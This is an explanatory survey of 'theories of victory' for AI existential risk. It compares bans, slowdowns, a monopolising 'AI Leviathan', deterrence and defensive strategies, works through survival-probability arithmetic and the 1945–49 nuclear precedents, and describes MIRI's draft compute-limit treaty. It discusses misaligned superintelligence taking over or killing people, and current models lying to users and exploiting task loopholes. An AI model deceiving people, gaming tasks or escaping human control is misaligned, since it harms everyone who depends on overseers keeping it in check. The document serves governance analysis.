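# Theories of victory for AI risk: how strategies are judged workable, unworkable or reckless, and why people disagree

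## What is a theory of victory?

A theory of victory for AI risk describes a lasting situation in which AI no longer threatens humanity's future and sets out a strategy for getting there. The threat is existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk to humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its makers might fail at alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend), or they might succeed and then use the system to seize power or win a war. How urgent this seems to people depends on their timelines, which are their estimates of how soon AI will reach a given level.

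The phrase comes from military planning. Katzke and Bullock of Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued for using it in AI governance in a 2024 essay, *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. They ask for an "endgame" in which existential risk from AI is negligible and humanity can still change course later, which they call optionality. They also ask for a plausible strategy that somebody can act on. Others had already used the phrase for AI. An earlier post by Katzke for Convergence Analysis quotes two older definitions and notes that researchers had published far more on how AI might cause a catastrophe than on how the world might avoid one.

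Military usage emphasizes the link between actions and outcome. Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, asks how the United States could prevail in a limited war with Russia or China, and treats a theory of victory as the causal logic within a strategy, meaning the reason to believe that its actions will produce the intended result. Roberts writes that a strategy without this logic is "a loose collection of initiatives and misplaced hope", and that nobody can test the logic if planners leave it unstated. Katzke and Bullock instead treat strategy as a component of the theory of victory, but they also require people to state their logic explicitly.

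They also keep the idea that winning has to last. In *Theory of Victory*, Bartholomees (2008) retells a conversation after the Vietnam War between an American colonel, Harry Summers, and a North Vietnamese officer. When Summers said that the Americans had won all the battles, the officer answered that this might be so but was also irrelevant.

A theory of victory describes an outcome in which the danger has been averted and explains how to reach it. It is easy to confuse with several related terms. A threat model is an account of how things go wrong, such as a company losing control of a superintelligent system it trained in a hurry to beat a competitor. A policy is a single measure, such as a law that makes chipmakers record every sale of advanced AI chips, which might make secret training runs harder. A theory of change is an account of how an organisation's own work would have effects,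 such as a research institute's plan to design a registry of chip sales, brief legislators and get the law passed. A theory of victory might describe a world in which nobody can train a superintelligent system, because inspectors whom all the major powers accept know where the chips are. It would also have to explain how the powers came to accept the inspectors.

The same registry could serve different theories of victory. Its records could support a worldwide ban, or help one country keep chips from its rivals and stay ahead. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare policy objectives by how well they fit different strategies. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looks desirable under almost every strategy they consider, while a bigger American lead over China looks less valuable to anyone who wants to preserve an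 international balance of power. Cases like the American lead are the practical argument for the concept, because organisations that never say what outcome they want can undo each other's work without noticing.

### Existential security

Katzke and Bullock want to reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is negligible indefinitely, or for long enough to plan the future with care. Ord popularized the term in the 2020 book *The Precipice*, describing it as a place where risk "is low and stays low". The "stays low" condition matters most because even a small risk accumulates over time if it persists.

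If the chance of catastrophe is *r* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. Halving the yearly risk would delay catastrophe on average, but the total risk would still approach 100% over a long enough period. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security*, quotes Ord's example of a much lower risk, 1% per century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be above 90%.

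Risk doesn't strictly have to keep falling if it is already low enough. Aird points out that a constant annual risk of 1 in 100 trillion would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. A commenter on *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* made much the same point about a rate so low that failure wouldn't be expected for many millions of years.

This is why advocates of existential security think that avoiding one danger at a time is not enough. Ord distinguishes preserving humanity's potential, which is like fighting the latest fire, from protecting it, which is like changing institutions so that fire never again poses a serious threat. A government could stop this year's dangerous training run and face a cheaper version of it the year after. A fix for one danger can also make another worse. Putting all advanced AI development inside one closely guarded project might reduce the chance of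 an accident but raise the chance that a few people end up with unchecked power. Katzke and Bullock add an analogy with chess, where beginners often do better by learning one sound arrangement of their pieces than by memorising every trap an opponent might set.

But their benchmark is less strict than their language. They ask for an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years". If the yearly risk is constant, an expected time of 1,000 years means a risk of nearly 10% per century, roughly ten times the level that Ord regards as merely a good start. That would hardly be negligible if it had to hold forever. The benchmark makes more sense as a target for a temporary period, in which people work out what long-term relationship with AI they want before failure becomes likely.

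### Is victory the right idea?

The obvious alternative is to treat AI risk as most societies treat fire, disease or air travel, as something institutions manage continually without ever finishing. Katzke and Bullock reply that this won't work for existential risk, because any non-negligible risk makes catastrophe almost certain in time. They are right if the risk never falls below some fixed level. Their argument is less persuasive if institutions keep reducing the risk. In Ord's series of falling risks, the risk never reaches zero and the work never ends, but catastrophe need not become almost certain.

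People still disagree about whether anyone can usefully describe the end state in advance. Those who doubt it will prefer institutions that can adapt and interventions that help across many futures. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a unit in a current course on AI governance, begins with this approach, presenting a strategy for people who don't know which world they are in. It lists Katzke and Bullock's essay as optional reading.

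One reader objected to the military model itself, commenting beneath Katzke and Bullock's essay that theories of victory grow out of the study of what failed in past wars, and that AI has no such record to learn from. The reader also doubted that any country could keep a monopoly on advanced AI, arguing that Soviet spies at Los Alamos had helped end the American nuclear monopoly and that in software the attacker always has the advantage. Katzke and Bullock replied that the Soviet Union still needed several years to build a bomb after stealing the secrets, and that a country with sufficiently advanced AI could perhaps use it to guard against theft. The second reply assumes the kind of overwhelming lead that was in dispute. The lack of a historical record is a good reason to distrust confidence in any particular plan, but a weaker reason not to ask people what they are aiming at.

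Military strategists also have doubts about the word "victory". Roberts reports three complaints: nuclear war has no winners, playing to win encourages escalation, and political leaders rarely define victory clearly enough to act on. Some of his colleagues prefer "theory of success" because national strategy seldom aims at defeating an adversary. Roberts keeps "victory" because he thinks Russian and Chinese leaders have framed their contests with the United States as zero-sum. By that criterion the word suits AI badly, at least where rival states share an interest in surviving. Bartholomees adds that victory in war is an assessment, and that people can legitimately assess the same outcome differently. For example, if one country ends up in charge of superintelligence, its government may see the outcome as security while every other country sees it as defeat.

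### The nuclear proposals of 1945 to 1949

The most complete precedent comes from the first years of the atomic bomb. The United States used two bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its first until 29 August 1949. For those four years the Americans had something close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. Several prominent people proposed what the world should do in that time.

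Before the bomb was ready, the physicist Niels Bohr had begun seeking an understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union that would head off an arms race. His strategy was to persuade Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill privately to take up the idea. According to Katzke and Bullock, Roosevelt showed interest but deferred to Churchill after Bohr's meeting with the prime minister went badly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a bleaker account in *Has man a future?* (1961), writing that neither leader paid attention and that Roosevelt died with Bohr's appeal unopened on his desk. In both accounts, the plan depended on two men and had no fallback once they declined.

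Russell made his own first attempt in *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), written in the week of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. It describes an end state in which an international authority has the sole power to make atomic bombs, controls all uranium and has enough armed force to protect both. He called this Utopian, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its weapons. His second route was "less Utopian and less desirable". The United States could use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and among close military allies, fighting one or two brief wars if necessary, and build a new League of Nations under its own leadership. Katzke and Bullock present this second route as Russell's proposal, which slightly overstates his position in August 1945, because he expected the US government's respect for international justice to rule it out.

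Russell became less hesitant. After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, in 1946, he urged the countries that favoured such control to form an alliance and threaten war unless Moscow admitted inspectors. Scholars still disagree about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, says that Russell proposed a conditional threat, meant to prevent a war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that he publicly supported a form of preventive war.

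A letter from Russell (1948) to Walter Marseille brings these readings closer together. Russell expected Western Europe to lose its cities and its educated class in a war, but still thought the war worthwhile, and he wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." A threat is hard to tell from a plan to fight when the person making it expects the other side to refuse. Russell also reported the view of professional strategists that the West should wait, because in a few years it would be stronger and Russia would still have no atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one less than sixteen months after the letter.

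Albert Einstein wanted nearly the same end state as Russell, a world government with authority over security, but rejected his strategy. Einstein thought that a preventive war would require a ground invasion of Europe and Asia and leave Western Europe in ruins, and that a world of rival nuclear states would also end in war. He therefore proposed inviting the Soviet Union into a federation and, if it refused, founding the federation without it while leaving membership open. He did not think a refusal would make matters worse: "We lose nothing not already lost." The two men disagreed partly because Russell saw the Soviet Union as another Nazi Germany, which would interpret patience as weakness, while Einstein gave more weight to the millions of lives its people had just lost to invasion.

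None of the three plans came about. States relied on mutual deterrence instead, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Katzke and Bullock do not call this existential security, because it lasts only as long as the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally. Anyone who favours continual risk management can cite the same decades as a success.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds best for incentives, since everyone has a reason to race if the first developer can expect a decisive advantage. It fails in several other respects. For example, a country building a nuclear bomb did not have to fear that the bomb would pursue its own aims, but the winner of a race to superintelligence might lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify the race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

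Companies also had little reason to want atomic bombs in peacetime, while general-purpose AI could bring medicines and profits to whoever builds it, so holding back means giving up more. AI's generality is also a reason for hope, because AI can strengthen defences, whereas a nuclear weapon can't stop another one already on its way. A government that stole a bomb design still needed years of industrial work, and it needed uranium, which Russell's international authority could have guarded. A stolen AI model is a finished product that can run wherever there are enough computers.

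### Earlier maps and the present candidates

Before Katzke and Bullock wrote, Maas (2022) had listed fifteen strategies for AI in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*. "Partisan" meant picking a champion and helping it reach advanced AI first. "Containing" meant coordinating so that nobody builds it, or nobody builds it soon. The fifteenth was a placeholder for strategies missing from the list. One commenter identified with ten of the fifteen and thought people should pursue nearly all of them. Maas agreed that a portfolio made sense under uncertainty, but warned that some strategies conflict, such as backing one champion and building a coalition.

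Another early list, by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, shows how loosely people used the idea. It included a scenario in which the first powerful system turns out to be aligned by chance, which would be a good outcome but gives people nothing to act on.

Katzke and Bullock cut the field to three: a moratorium, an "AI Leviathan" that enforces a monopoly on advanced AI, and defensive acceleration. The IAPS report has nine. Most of the current argument concerns six routes:

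- A ban: an international halt to AI development above a set level, with no fixed end date.
- A verified slowdown: an agreement under which frontier development continues at a limited pace that rivals can check.
- A lead for one trusted actor: a company, country or coalition reaches superintelligence first and uses its position to keep the world safe.
- Deterrence: states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI.
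- Safety work by AI systems: developers use AI to do the research needed to make more capable AI safe.
- Distributed defence: governments and companies speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, and strengthen public institutions, without central control of AI.

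## How do people judge whether a strategy is workable or reckless?

Katzke and Bullock of Convergence Analysis propose five tests for a theory of victory. The end state should be secure and preserve future options. The strategy should be plausible and prescriptive, which means it gives people something to do. The theory should also be robust, passing the other four tests in every plausible future. These tests quickly rule out ideas that nobody could act on, but they are less help in choosing among the six main routes because they leave out how likely a plan is to succeed and what happens if people try it and fail.

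### The Convergence tests

Security is the easiest test to quantify. With a constant yearly risk *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, so a 90% chance of surviving a century requires a yearly risk of about 0.1%, and a 99% chance requires about 0.01%. Katzke and Bullock's benchmark, an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years, covers very different levels of safety. The chance of surviving a century is about 72% if the expected time is 300 years and about 97% if it is 3,000 years.

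How long an arrangement has to last matters as much as its yearly risk of collapse. An agreement with a 0.5% yearly risk has about a 90% chance of holding for 20 years but only a 37% chance of holding for 200. It might be good enough as a transition to something else but not as an end state. The yearly risk can also change. In the comments on Katzke and Bullock's essay, one reader suggested an end state in which a few powerful actors get along or deter each other. Another replied that such a truce would not survive as AI grew more capable, and would probably be replaced by something else within a few years.

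Katzke and Bullock's optionality test is whether a strategy avoids locking in a dystopia or even a mediocre future. Their "AI Leviathan", an AI-backed authority with a monopoly on advanced AI, could pass the security test but fail the optionality test, because nobody might be able to correct a mistake in its design. Keeping the authority under human control would help, but then a malicious or unwise person could try to take control of it.

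Some proposals keep options open in gentler ways. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an "off switch", an international ability to monitor and restrict AI that governments could build before deciding whether to halt development. Both ideas carry security risks, because a temporary agreement can lapse at a bad moment and governments may never use the off switch. Forethought acknowledges that some of its suggestions might conflict with reducing existential risk.

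The tests for the strategy are looser. Katzke and Bullock's example of an implausible strategy is persuading every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. Their example of a strategy that isn't prescriptive is hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier halts progress. Few people would defend either. Katzke and Bullock judge that all three of their own candidates pass the same tests. They call a moratorium plausible even though it needs unprecedented global coordination. They call the Leviathan plausible in worlds where somebody has solved the problem of controlling AI, and prescriptive even though they can't say who should build it or when it should receive its powers.

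Robustness, by contrast, is too strict a test. Katzke and Bullock define a scenario as a combination of features such as timelines, the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of technical safety. Five features with three possible values each would give 243 scenarios, and almost any plan would fail in some of them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that people can reason through a few scenarios directly but need more complicated methods for many.

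A less demanding version would be to look for strategies that do tolerably well in most futures. Suppose one strategy has a 90% chance of a good outcome if rival governments cooperate and a 10% chance if they don't, while another has a 60% chance if they cooperate and a 50% chance if they don't. The second is more robust. If cooperation is 50% likely, it is also the better bet, with an overall chance of 55% against 50%. But if cooperation is 70% likely, the first strategy is better, with 66% against 57%. People who are confident about which future they are in will therefore care less about robustness, and they may be right to.

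### Adoption, success and harm

People may reject a strategy because they think governments or companies will never adopt it, that it wouldn't work if they did, or that trying it would do harm. Critics often fail to separate these objections, although they need different answers. For example, a poll showing strong public support for a ban would be some evidence that governments might adopt one, but not that it would work.

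A simple formula keeps them apart. Let *a* be the chance that the necessary actors adopt the strategy, and *s* the chance of a good outcome if they do. Let *b* be the chance of a good outcome if people attempt the strategy in vain, and *d* the chance if nobody tries. The value of trying is then

V = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*b* − *d*

Trying a strategy improves the odds if V is positive and worsens them if V is negative. The first complaint is that *a* is low, and the second is that *s* is no higher than *d*. The third is usually that *b* is lower than *d*, so a failed attempt leaves the world worse off. It can also be that *s* is lower than *d*, so even success does harm. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real strategy.

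| Imaginary strategy | *a* | *s* | *b* | *d* | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot, harmless if it fails | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.015 |
| Long shot, slightly harmful if it fails | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.004 |
| Popular, very harmful if it fails | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Popular, harmful if it succeeds | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.03 |

The first long shot fails 19 times out of 20 and is still worth attempting, so "it will never happen" isn't a sufficient objection. But when *a* is 5%, a failed attempt has to reduce the chance of a good outcome by only about 1.6 percentage points to cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can estimate *b* that precisely, which is one reason arguments about ambitious proposals are so hard to settle. The third strategy has a good chance of adoption but is still reckless, because it would need a 75% chance to break even.

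Einstein and Russell disagreed about *b* in the 1940s. Einstein thought that nothing would be lost by inviting the Soviet Union into a world federation if Moscow refused, which means that *b* equals *d*. Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow admitted inspectors, but in his 1948 letter to Marseille he doubted that the Russians would yield without a war. On that view, whether the threat was worth making depended almost entirely on how bad the war would be.

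A failed attempt can also leave the world better off. A campaign for a treaty might collapse but leave behind better inspection technology and officials who understand the problem. If that raised *b* from 0.50 to 0.51 in the first row, V would rise from 0.015 to about 0.025. Katzke and Bullock recommend that people with no clear favourite do work that supports several theories of victory at once, such as raising public awareness or strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance.

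Some published comparisons rate viability and risk separately. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* rates a global moratorium as the least viable of three strategies and the pursuit of strategic advantage as the most intrinsically risky. Its preferred strategy depends on timelines and the difficulty of alignment. Low viability mostly means a low *a*, while intrinsic risk means a low *s*, a low *b* or both, so neither ranking alone shows which strategy is better.

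Katzke and Futerman make the third complaint about a race to superintelligence. They warn of war between great powers, loss of control over the systems and damage to liberal democracy. War could break out before anyone won the race, so it belongs mainly under *b*. The other two dangers can come with victory, so an American programme could reach superintelligence first, as planned, and still leave Americans worse off.

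People also disagree about *d*, the chance of a good outcome without the strategy. In the third row of the table, the overall chance of a good outcome if people try the strategy is 47%. Someone who puts *d* at 50% will call the strategy reckless, while someone who puts it at 20% will call it a large improvement. But people who are pessimistic about *d* tend to be pessimistic about the other numbers too. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that the present course has a high likelihood of catastrophe, yet they judge every route they consider except a halt to be unacceptably risky. They must think that the other routes offer poor odds too.

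A comparison of strategies can mislead if it leaves out what happens after one fails. Katzke and Bullock write that the Leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. Suppose the first chance is 40% and the second is 30%. Under their rule the Leviathan isn't worth it, although it would turn out well 60% of the time and the moratorium would hold only 30% of the time. Trying for a moratorium is better only if people can still fall back on the Leviathan when the attempt fails. If the fallback still has a 60% chance of turning out well, the combined chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. On these assumptions it is always better to try for the moratorium first, unless the failed attempt makes the fallback less likely to work, perhaps because the most careful developer lost its lead while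 it waited.

The formula treats adoption as all or nothing, although governments may pass only part of a plan. It also ignores what the same people and money could achieve elsewhere. A campaign with a V of 0.015 is a poor use of them if another project would have achieved 0.03, so a strategy needs more than a positive V to count as tractable. A single organisation rarely decides whether a campaign happens. It can only raise *a* slightly, and in the first row each extra percentage point of *a* adds just 0.003 to V.

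It can be hard to tell whether a strategy would do more good than harm. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, a grantmaker writes that funders lacked the "strategic clarity and forecasting ability" to tell which intermediate goals were net-positive. The grantmaker gives this as one reason for not spending money on AI governance as quickly as they would like.

### Comparing strategies on several risks at once

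A single probability of a "good outcome" doesn't show which disasters a strategy prevents and which it makes more likely. Delaney and colleagues at IAPS consider the dangers separately when they compare nine "strategic visions", broad views of how to get through the arrival of powerful AI. According to BlueDot, they place the visions on two axes: private or government control, and centralized or distributed development. The visions also differ in their assumptions about how countries will behave towards each other.

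Each vision receives four ratings. Three cover the risks the authors consider most severe: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. The fourth covers feasibility. Green means low risk or high feasibility, red means the reverse, and yellow is in between. The ratings are the four authors' subjective judgements, as they themselves state.

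The ratings are still useful for finding disagreements, because a reader who would have coloured a cell differently can point to that cell. But they don't show how to weigh a green on takeover against a red on concentration of power, so two people could accept every rating and still choose different visions. None of the four ratings specifically covers what happens when people try to achieve a vision and fail, which is often the main worry about the more ambitious ones.

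Delaney and colleagues also consider how well policy objectives suit the different visions. Better cybersecurity at AI developers suits almost all of them. A country trying to keep its lead doesn't want rivals to steal its models, and neither does an international body trying to enforce a halt. A bigger American lead over China suits the visions less well.

This last finding is a problem for lists of policies meant to suit everyone. Whether a policy counts as "low-regret" depends on which futures its authors had in mind. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead among its aims, on the grounds that this would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. That argument is reasonable if the United States uses the time well. But someone who thinks a growing American lead would frighten China into racing harder,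 or into sabotage, would expect to regret the policy a great deal.

Other groups spell out the futures they test policies against. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, written for European policymakers, sets out five scenarios and selects twenty policy options that perform well in all of them. CFG also assesses how urgent, how politically tractable and how hard to carry out each option is. These checks matter because a policy can do well in every scenario and still have no chance of passing in parliament.

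A set of robust policies may also be too weak to add up to a strategy. For example, good cybersecurity makes a ban easier to enforce but doesn't create one. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh accepts that taking good policy opportunities as they arise makes sense if there are many useful intermediate goals that don't conflict. Parikh isn't sure there are, because a policy's value often depends on the wider plan. Katzke and Bullock say that if few policies help across several theories of victory, people might do better to "go all in" on one theory or a small compatible group.

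### Finding what a proposal takes for granted

Estimating any of these chances requires knowing what a proposal assumes. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, set out a method for finding the assumptions in a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They apply it to five American proposals:

- OpenAI's 2023 description of its own approach to catastrophic risk.
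- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, from three civil society groups.
- *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 scholars.
- SB-1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.
- A framework from four US senators for reducing extreme risks from AI.

The method first breaks each proposal into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. The researchers then check whether the parts fit together. They compare "who" with "how" to see whether the people named in the proposal could use the tools it gives them, and "how" with "why" and "what" to see whether the tools would achieve the goal. For example, a proposal that relies on reports of AI incidents assumes that somebody has a consistent way of reporting them.

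Four of the five proposals assume that government has enough skilled staff for technical work such as setting standards. Four also assume that independent auditors exist and can examine advanced AI systems. All five rely on risk management standards, on companies disclosing information about AI development, and on developers, users and government sharing information. The proposals have much less in common on technical measures. Only two or three, not always the same ones, assume that preventing model theft, watermarking AI output or monitoring the use of computing power would be effective. Only SB-1047 assumes that developers can shut down a model completely.

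Narayanan and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with the assumptions that proposals share, since making one of them true helps several proposals at once. Relying on the same assumptions also exposes those proposals to the same problems. For example, the report cites research showing that auditors often lack independence and work to poorly defined standards, which will weaken four apparently different proposals unless it improves.

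The method can also show that people who seem to be allies want different things. The 24 scholars and the sponsors of SB-1047 both worried about catastrophic risks, but the scholars wanted the government to license advanced AI and the bill did not include licensing. Conversely, a dispute that looks like a clash of values may depend on a factual question that people could investigate, such as whether a company can stop a determined thief from stealing a model.

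An appendix to the CSET report sorts assumptions into four kinds: facts about the world, the capacity of the people involved, whether the tools work, and values. It notes that these assumptions depend on one another. For example, the belief that government should have the main oversight role is a value, but acting on it makes sense only if government has the resources to do the job.

The researchers don't judge whether any proposal is good or estimate how likely an assumption is to be true. When a proposal doesn't mention an assumption, they leave the entry blank, which doesn't necessarily mean that its authors reject the assumption. They also leave out *when* to govern, because the proposals rarely discuss the order of their steps. That omission would matter a lot for a theory of victory. For example, governments that announced a halt before they could detect secret training runs might give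 an advantage to whoever was best at hiding them.

A 2026 report from IFP, an American policy think tank, analyzes a public letter in a similar way. In the letter, published in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. IFP splits the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace it is a good response. A reader can accept the first two claims and still reject the third.

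### Plans that need many things to go right

Some plans look sensible at every step and still have poor odds as a whole. The author of *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes this complaint about the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, while calling it the best plan from any leading AI company. The author lists eight conditions that the plan needs:

1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
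2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out protections.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. The AI systems that help with alignment research are themselves aligned, or people can spot misalignment easily, or the research can go ahead safely without it.
6. Google in the future devotes enough computing power to alignment and doesn't spend it on something more profitable.
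7. AI that is capable enough to solve alignment isn't already an existential threat.
8. Strong AI that falls short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

The author argues that the plan fails if any one of these conditions is false. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Raising that to 90% would require each condition to have a nearly 99% chance of being true.

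But the conditions are probably not independent. If AI progress is gradual, it is easier to predict, leaves more time to respond and gives testers more practice. Suppose there is an 80% chance that progress is gradual, in which case each condition has a 97% chance of being true, and a 20% chance that it is abrupt, in which case each has a 62% chance. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight are true rises to about 63%. With eight conditions at 90% each, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how they are related.

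Correlation between conditions can also make a plan less likely to succeed. The seventh and eighth conditions conflict, because the more capable an AI system has to be to solve alignment, the more likely it is to be dangerous. Parikh's plans contain similar conflicts. A pause requires AI progress to be slow enough for society to react before a catastrophe, but fast enough that people don't get used to the danger and fail to act. A joint international project requires progress to be fast enough to stay ahead of outsiders, but not so fast that one member can use the shared system to take over.

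Another reply is that people can revise a plan when a condition turns out to be false. Katzke and Bullock expect a robust theory of victory to consist of conditional instructions, with a different end state and strategy for each scenario. If people noticed half of the failures in time and found a replacement, each of Google's conditions would in effect have a 95% chance of being met, and the chance of meeting all eight would be about 66% if they were independent. This reply is strongest for mistakes that show up early, such as a bad forecast of the pace of progress. It is weaker if the tests miss a dangerous capability, because people may have no warning that they need to revise the plan.

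The essay recommends preparing several routes that work under different conditions. If three independent routes each had a 50% chance of working, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. The author sees some of this breadth in Google's plan, which tries to stop a model from pursuing misaligned goals and to limit the damage if it does. But backups help only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat both of Google's defences. A commenter on the essay suggested adding measures that take little effort and don't interfere with anything else, such as training models on more stories in which AI behaves well, but conceded that the stories would probably have little effect.

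The author also concludes from Barnett and Scher's report that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions is an unreliable way to compare plans, though, because the total depends on how finely the writer divides them. "Governments halt AI development" can be counted as one condition or split into many, including American consent, Chinese consent, working inspections, control of the chip supply and the survival of the agreement through several changes of government. A company that publishes a detailed plan also gives its critics more conditions to count than one that publishes a slogan. The author partly recognises this problem in a footnote, which says that the conditions' joint probability is what matters and their number is only a rough guide.

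## Could governments ban the development of superintelligence?

The case for a ban starts from the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system. An automated training process sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine an AI model's behaviour, and nobody can read them well enough to say why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add that companies still can't reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Preventing either should be easier than controlling a system smarter than its makers.

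If that is right, whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it. It might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The danger would be the same whichever country built it, so the United States and China should each prefer that nobody does. And because a single project anywhere could be fatal, a country can't protect itself by stopping only its own projects.

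Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since societies guard against far smaller dangers in industries such as nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Whether a government would agree to a ban depends on how it weighs the risk of losing control of superintelligence against the benefit of controlling it first. Suppose controlling the first superintelligence is worth +1 to a country, a rival controlling it is worth −1, and losing control is worth −10 to everyone. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives one country's expected result under these invented values.

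| Chance of losing control | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival holds back: build | Rival builds: hold back | Rival builds: build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +0.45 | −1.45 | −0.50 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.20 | −2.80 | −2.00 |

At a 5% risk, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither built. At 20%, a country does better by building only if its rival is building too. With these values, the switch happens at about 9%. Two governments that both put the risk at 20% could therefore keep an agreement not to build, provided each could verify that the other was complying. A ban thus depends on shared beliefs about the danger and on good verification.

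### Who wants a ban, and on what?

Advocates of a ban disagree about where AI development should stop. MIRI wants to halt it well short of superintelligence, before AI can automate AI research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would also stop short of superintelligence, before general-purpose AI can compete with human experts. Convergence Analysis quotes his argument that less powerful systems could provide nearly all the benefits people really want. He argues that humanity could still build stronger systems later, after judging them safe, but probably couldn't reverse a decision to build them now.

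In a harsher proposal, published in *TIME* in 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also called for a ceiling on computing power for training that would fall as algorithms improved. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause on training the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control.

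The best-known call for a ban leaves most of these questions open. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, and the institute says the signatories include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is evidence that the idea has support across political lines, but not that the signatories would accept the inspections and penalties needed to enforce it. In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of how the prohibition could work in practice.

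### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft, published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They would form its initial Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would handle the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join, either to gain access to AI chips or under pressure from sanctions.

The draft's main limits apply to training runs, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

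| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation leading developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set the limit low to allow for errors and for improvements in algorithms.

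Inspectors can't enforce a training limit unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by NVIDIA, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Private companies could keep their large data centres, but inspectors would monitor them.

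Authorities would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The supply chain makes this easier because the Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them.

At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much more communication than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

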